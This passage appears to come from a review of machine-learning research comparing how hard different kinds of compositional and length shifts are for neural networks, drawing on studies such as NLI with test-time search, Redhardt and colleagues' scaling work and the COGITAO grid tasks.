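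The gain comes from changing how the learner uses its networks at test time, on the same split. A large language model also benefited from worked examples in the prompt and a similar procedure to follow, though new compositions remained difficult for it. The difficulty of a shift can therefore depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself.

### Search can reverse the order

Macfarlane and colleagues found a clearer reversal in three simpler tests on lists of 20 numbers. In the first, networks learned to shift a list by 1 to 5 places and then had to shift it by 6 to 10. In the second, they learned to shift by 7 to 9 places and then had to shift by 1 to 3. In the third, they learned more than 20 operations separately and then had to apply two or more in a row. All the networks were small, trained from scratch and near-perfect in accuracy on familiar tasks.

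| | Larger shifts | Smaller shifts | Combined operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with examples as input | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| LPN with search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| NLI without search | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| NLI with search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

Combined operations were the easiest for NLI without search but the hardest when the same trained network used search, though all three scores with search were high.

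The search begins with NLI's first proposed program and many random variations of it. It runs each program on the example inputs, measures how well the results match the example outputs, and adjusts the program to improve the match. The first proposal therefore doesn't have to be right. After 100 adjustments, the network applies the resulting program to the new input.

Search alone was not enough, as the scores for LPN show. NLI had also learned reusable symbols. One symbol meant "shift by one place" and another meant "shift by two", and the search produced a shift of eight by using the first symbol four times and the second twice. Removing either the step-by-step execution or the use of separate symbols cut accuracy on shifted data from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

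Training the network further on each test task's examples, which changes its weights instead of its program, did not help much either. This method scored 0% on the larger shifts and 14% on combined operations. Adjusting a program made of reusable parts worked far better on these tests than adjusting the whole network.

Search helps only when the learner has something to check its answers against. A list-shifting task includes examples of the correct result, but a picture of an unfamiliar red square doesn't. Search could therefore make programming shifts easier than picture-naming shifts for a learner that can use it, without changing their order of difficulty for one that can't.

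### More data and larger models

An axis that is hard only for small models may change rank as models grow. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied this in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, using multilayer perceptrons, the simplest standard type of neural network, trained from scratch. Each task combined a few modules from a larger set, and they tested the networks on combinations not used in training.

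In their main set of tasks, each module is a table of weights Θₖ with a strength zₖ. The correct output for an input x is

y = Ω · ReLU( Σ zₖ Θₖ x ),

where the sum runs over the chosen modules, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a table of weights shared by all tasks. With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three, and with 32 modules there are 4,960. Twice as many parts thus give almost nine times as many combinations, even before counting the different strengths.

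Generalisation improved as the number of possible combinations grew, even when training left out the same share of them. Larger networks also did better, provided there was enough data. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can represent the general rule, to any chosen accuracy, with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. Memorising every combination takes far more capacity as modules are added, so the rule becomes the solution that needs less capacity.

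*COGITAO* reports the opposite for its own tasks. Increasing the looped transformer from 1 million to 25 million parameters didn't noticeably improve accuracy on new combinations or greater depth, and neither did giving the grid transformer 1 million examples instead of 100,000. The two results are compatible because Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks, while Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues added more pictures for the same few sequences of three operations. A network can easily memorise a handful of sequences, and training on more pictures of each doesn't require it to learn a more general rule.

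The number of parts available to combine can greatly affect how hard a shift is, even when the kind of shift and the share of combinations held out stay the same. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) taught a robot instructions made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training it on one third of the possible instructions. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, the robot succeeded on 85.1% of the unseen instructions. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it succeeded on 29%. Each verb appeared in about ten training instructions on average in the larger set, but only four in the smaller one.

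More data can also help without making a shift easy. *-CFQ* found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on compositional splits of its database questions, but the splits stayed hard at every training size.

### Which parts appear together

Redhardt and colleagues tested which combinations of modules a training set has to include. Networks failed when a module never appeared in training, and also when the modules formed two groups that were never combined, even though every module appeared. They did worse when some modules were rare, but had no trouble when a few were much more common than the rest.

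A small example shows why separate groups are a problem. Suppose each part stands for a hidden number, and combining two parts multiplies their numbers. Parts A and B stand for 2 and 3, and parts C and D stand for 5 and 7. In the training data, A with B gives 6 and C with D gives 35. These results would be the same if A and B stood for −2 and −3, so the training data isn't enough to determine whether A with C gives 10 or −10.

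The mixed-concepts split in DeepCoder has this structure, because its training programs never combine operations from the two groups. It is a milder case, since a learner that knows what each operation does can work out the result of any sequence. But the training programs give no direct evidence about how the groups interact, whereas those in the reversed-order split at least contain both. If a learner does worse on mixed concepts, this lack of evidence may be the cause, rather than any general difficulty with mixing concepts. The structural tests in COGS raised the same issue.

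### Which orders hold across learners

The table lists the orders from these studies, with the easiest axis first:

| Study | Learner | Axes | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems | Complexity, combined skills, new strategies | One extra level of complexity; combined skills; new strategies |
| Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues | Three networks with rotary encodings, 1 million parameters, trained from scratch | Changes to grids and objects, depth, new combinations | More objects; larger grids; larger or more complicated objects; depth; new combinations |
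| Same study | Plain transformer, 1 million parameters, trained from scratch | Same axes | More objects; larger or more complicated objects; depth and larger grids; new combinations |
| Same study, movements only | Grid transformer, 1 million parameters, trained from scratch | Depth, new combinations | New combinations; depth (in three of four cases) |
| Same study | Gemini 3 Pro, five examples in the prompt, operations named | Grid size, number of objects, depth, new combinations | Larger grids and more objects; depth; new combinations |
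| Macfarlane and colleagues | NLI without search, small, trained from scratch | Larger shifts, smaller shifts, combined operations | Combined operations; both kinds of shift |
| Same study | The same network with search | Same axes | Both kinds of shift; combined operations |

The most consistent result is that adding objects to a grid is easier than composing operations. It held for the four small networks, Gemini 3 Pro and o3. It is less certain whether greater depth or new combinations are harder, because their order reversed when the operations changed. Where larger grids ranked in difficulty depended on the network.

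The order of difficulty can also be similar across models within a single kind of shift. Redhardt and colleagues prompted four image generators for 27 kinds of unusual scene, such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The kinds that were hard for one generator tended to be hard for the others. Three of the four generators belong to the Stable Diffusion family, so the similarity may partly reflect similar designs and training data.

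### The lack of a common unit

Even a stable order would depend on how far each study moved along each axis. Suppose a model trained on problems of up to five steps gets each step right 95% of the time, and an unfamiliar pair of operations reduces its chance of solving a problem by 30%. It then solves 77% of ordinary five-step problems, 74% of six-step problems and 54% of five-step problems with one unfamiliar pair. New combinations look harder than extra length if the test adds one step, but easier if it adds ten, because the model solves only 46% of 15-step problems. The data provide no basis for deciding whether one unfamiliar pair should count as equal to one extra step or to ten.

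Even within one axis, a step of one level in *OMEGA* can be arbitrary, and it needn't be the same size for different kinds of problem. Going from level 2 to level 3 makes a logic puzzle larger by one person or attribute, and accuracy after training was 83%. In the problems about distributing letters, the same step raises the total from 6–8 letters to 9–10, and accuracy was 0%. For common divisors, it raises the number of digits from 10–12 to 15–20.

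The choice of unit can't change the ranking if the smallest possible step along one axis reduces accuracy more than a large step along another. The coloured grids come close to this, since leaving a single sequence out of training reduced accuracy to about zero, while doubling the number of objects left it at 79% or more. But the size of even that smallest step depends on the training set. The missing sequence was one of only a few that the networks could have learned from, and the experiments with more modules suggest that the same omission would matter less in a larger training set.

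Another option is to measure every shift by the number of extra training examples a learner needs to recover the accuracy it had on familiar data. This would put length and new combinations on one scale. But the scale would depend on the learner, since NLI with search needed no extra training for shifts that other networks couldn't handle at all. Researchers who want to compare axes could at least test several distances along each one and publish the whole curve, so that readers can see where the order of difficulty changes.
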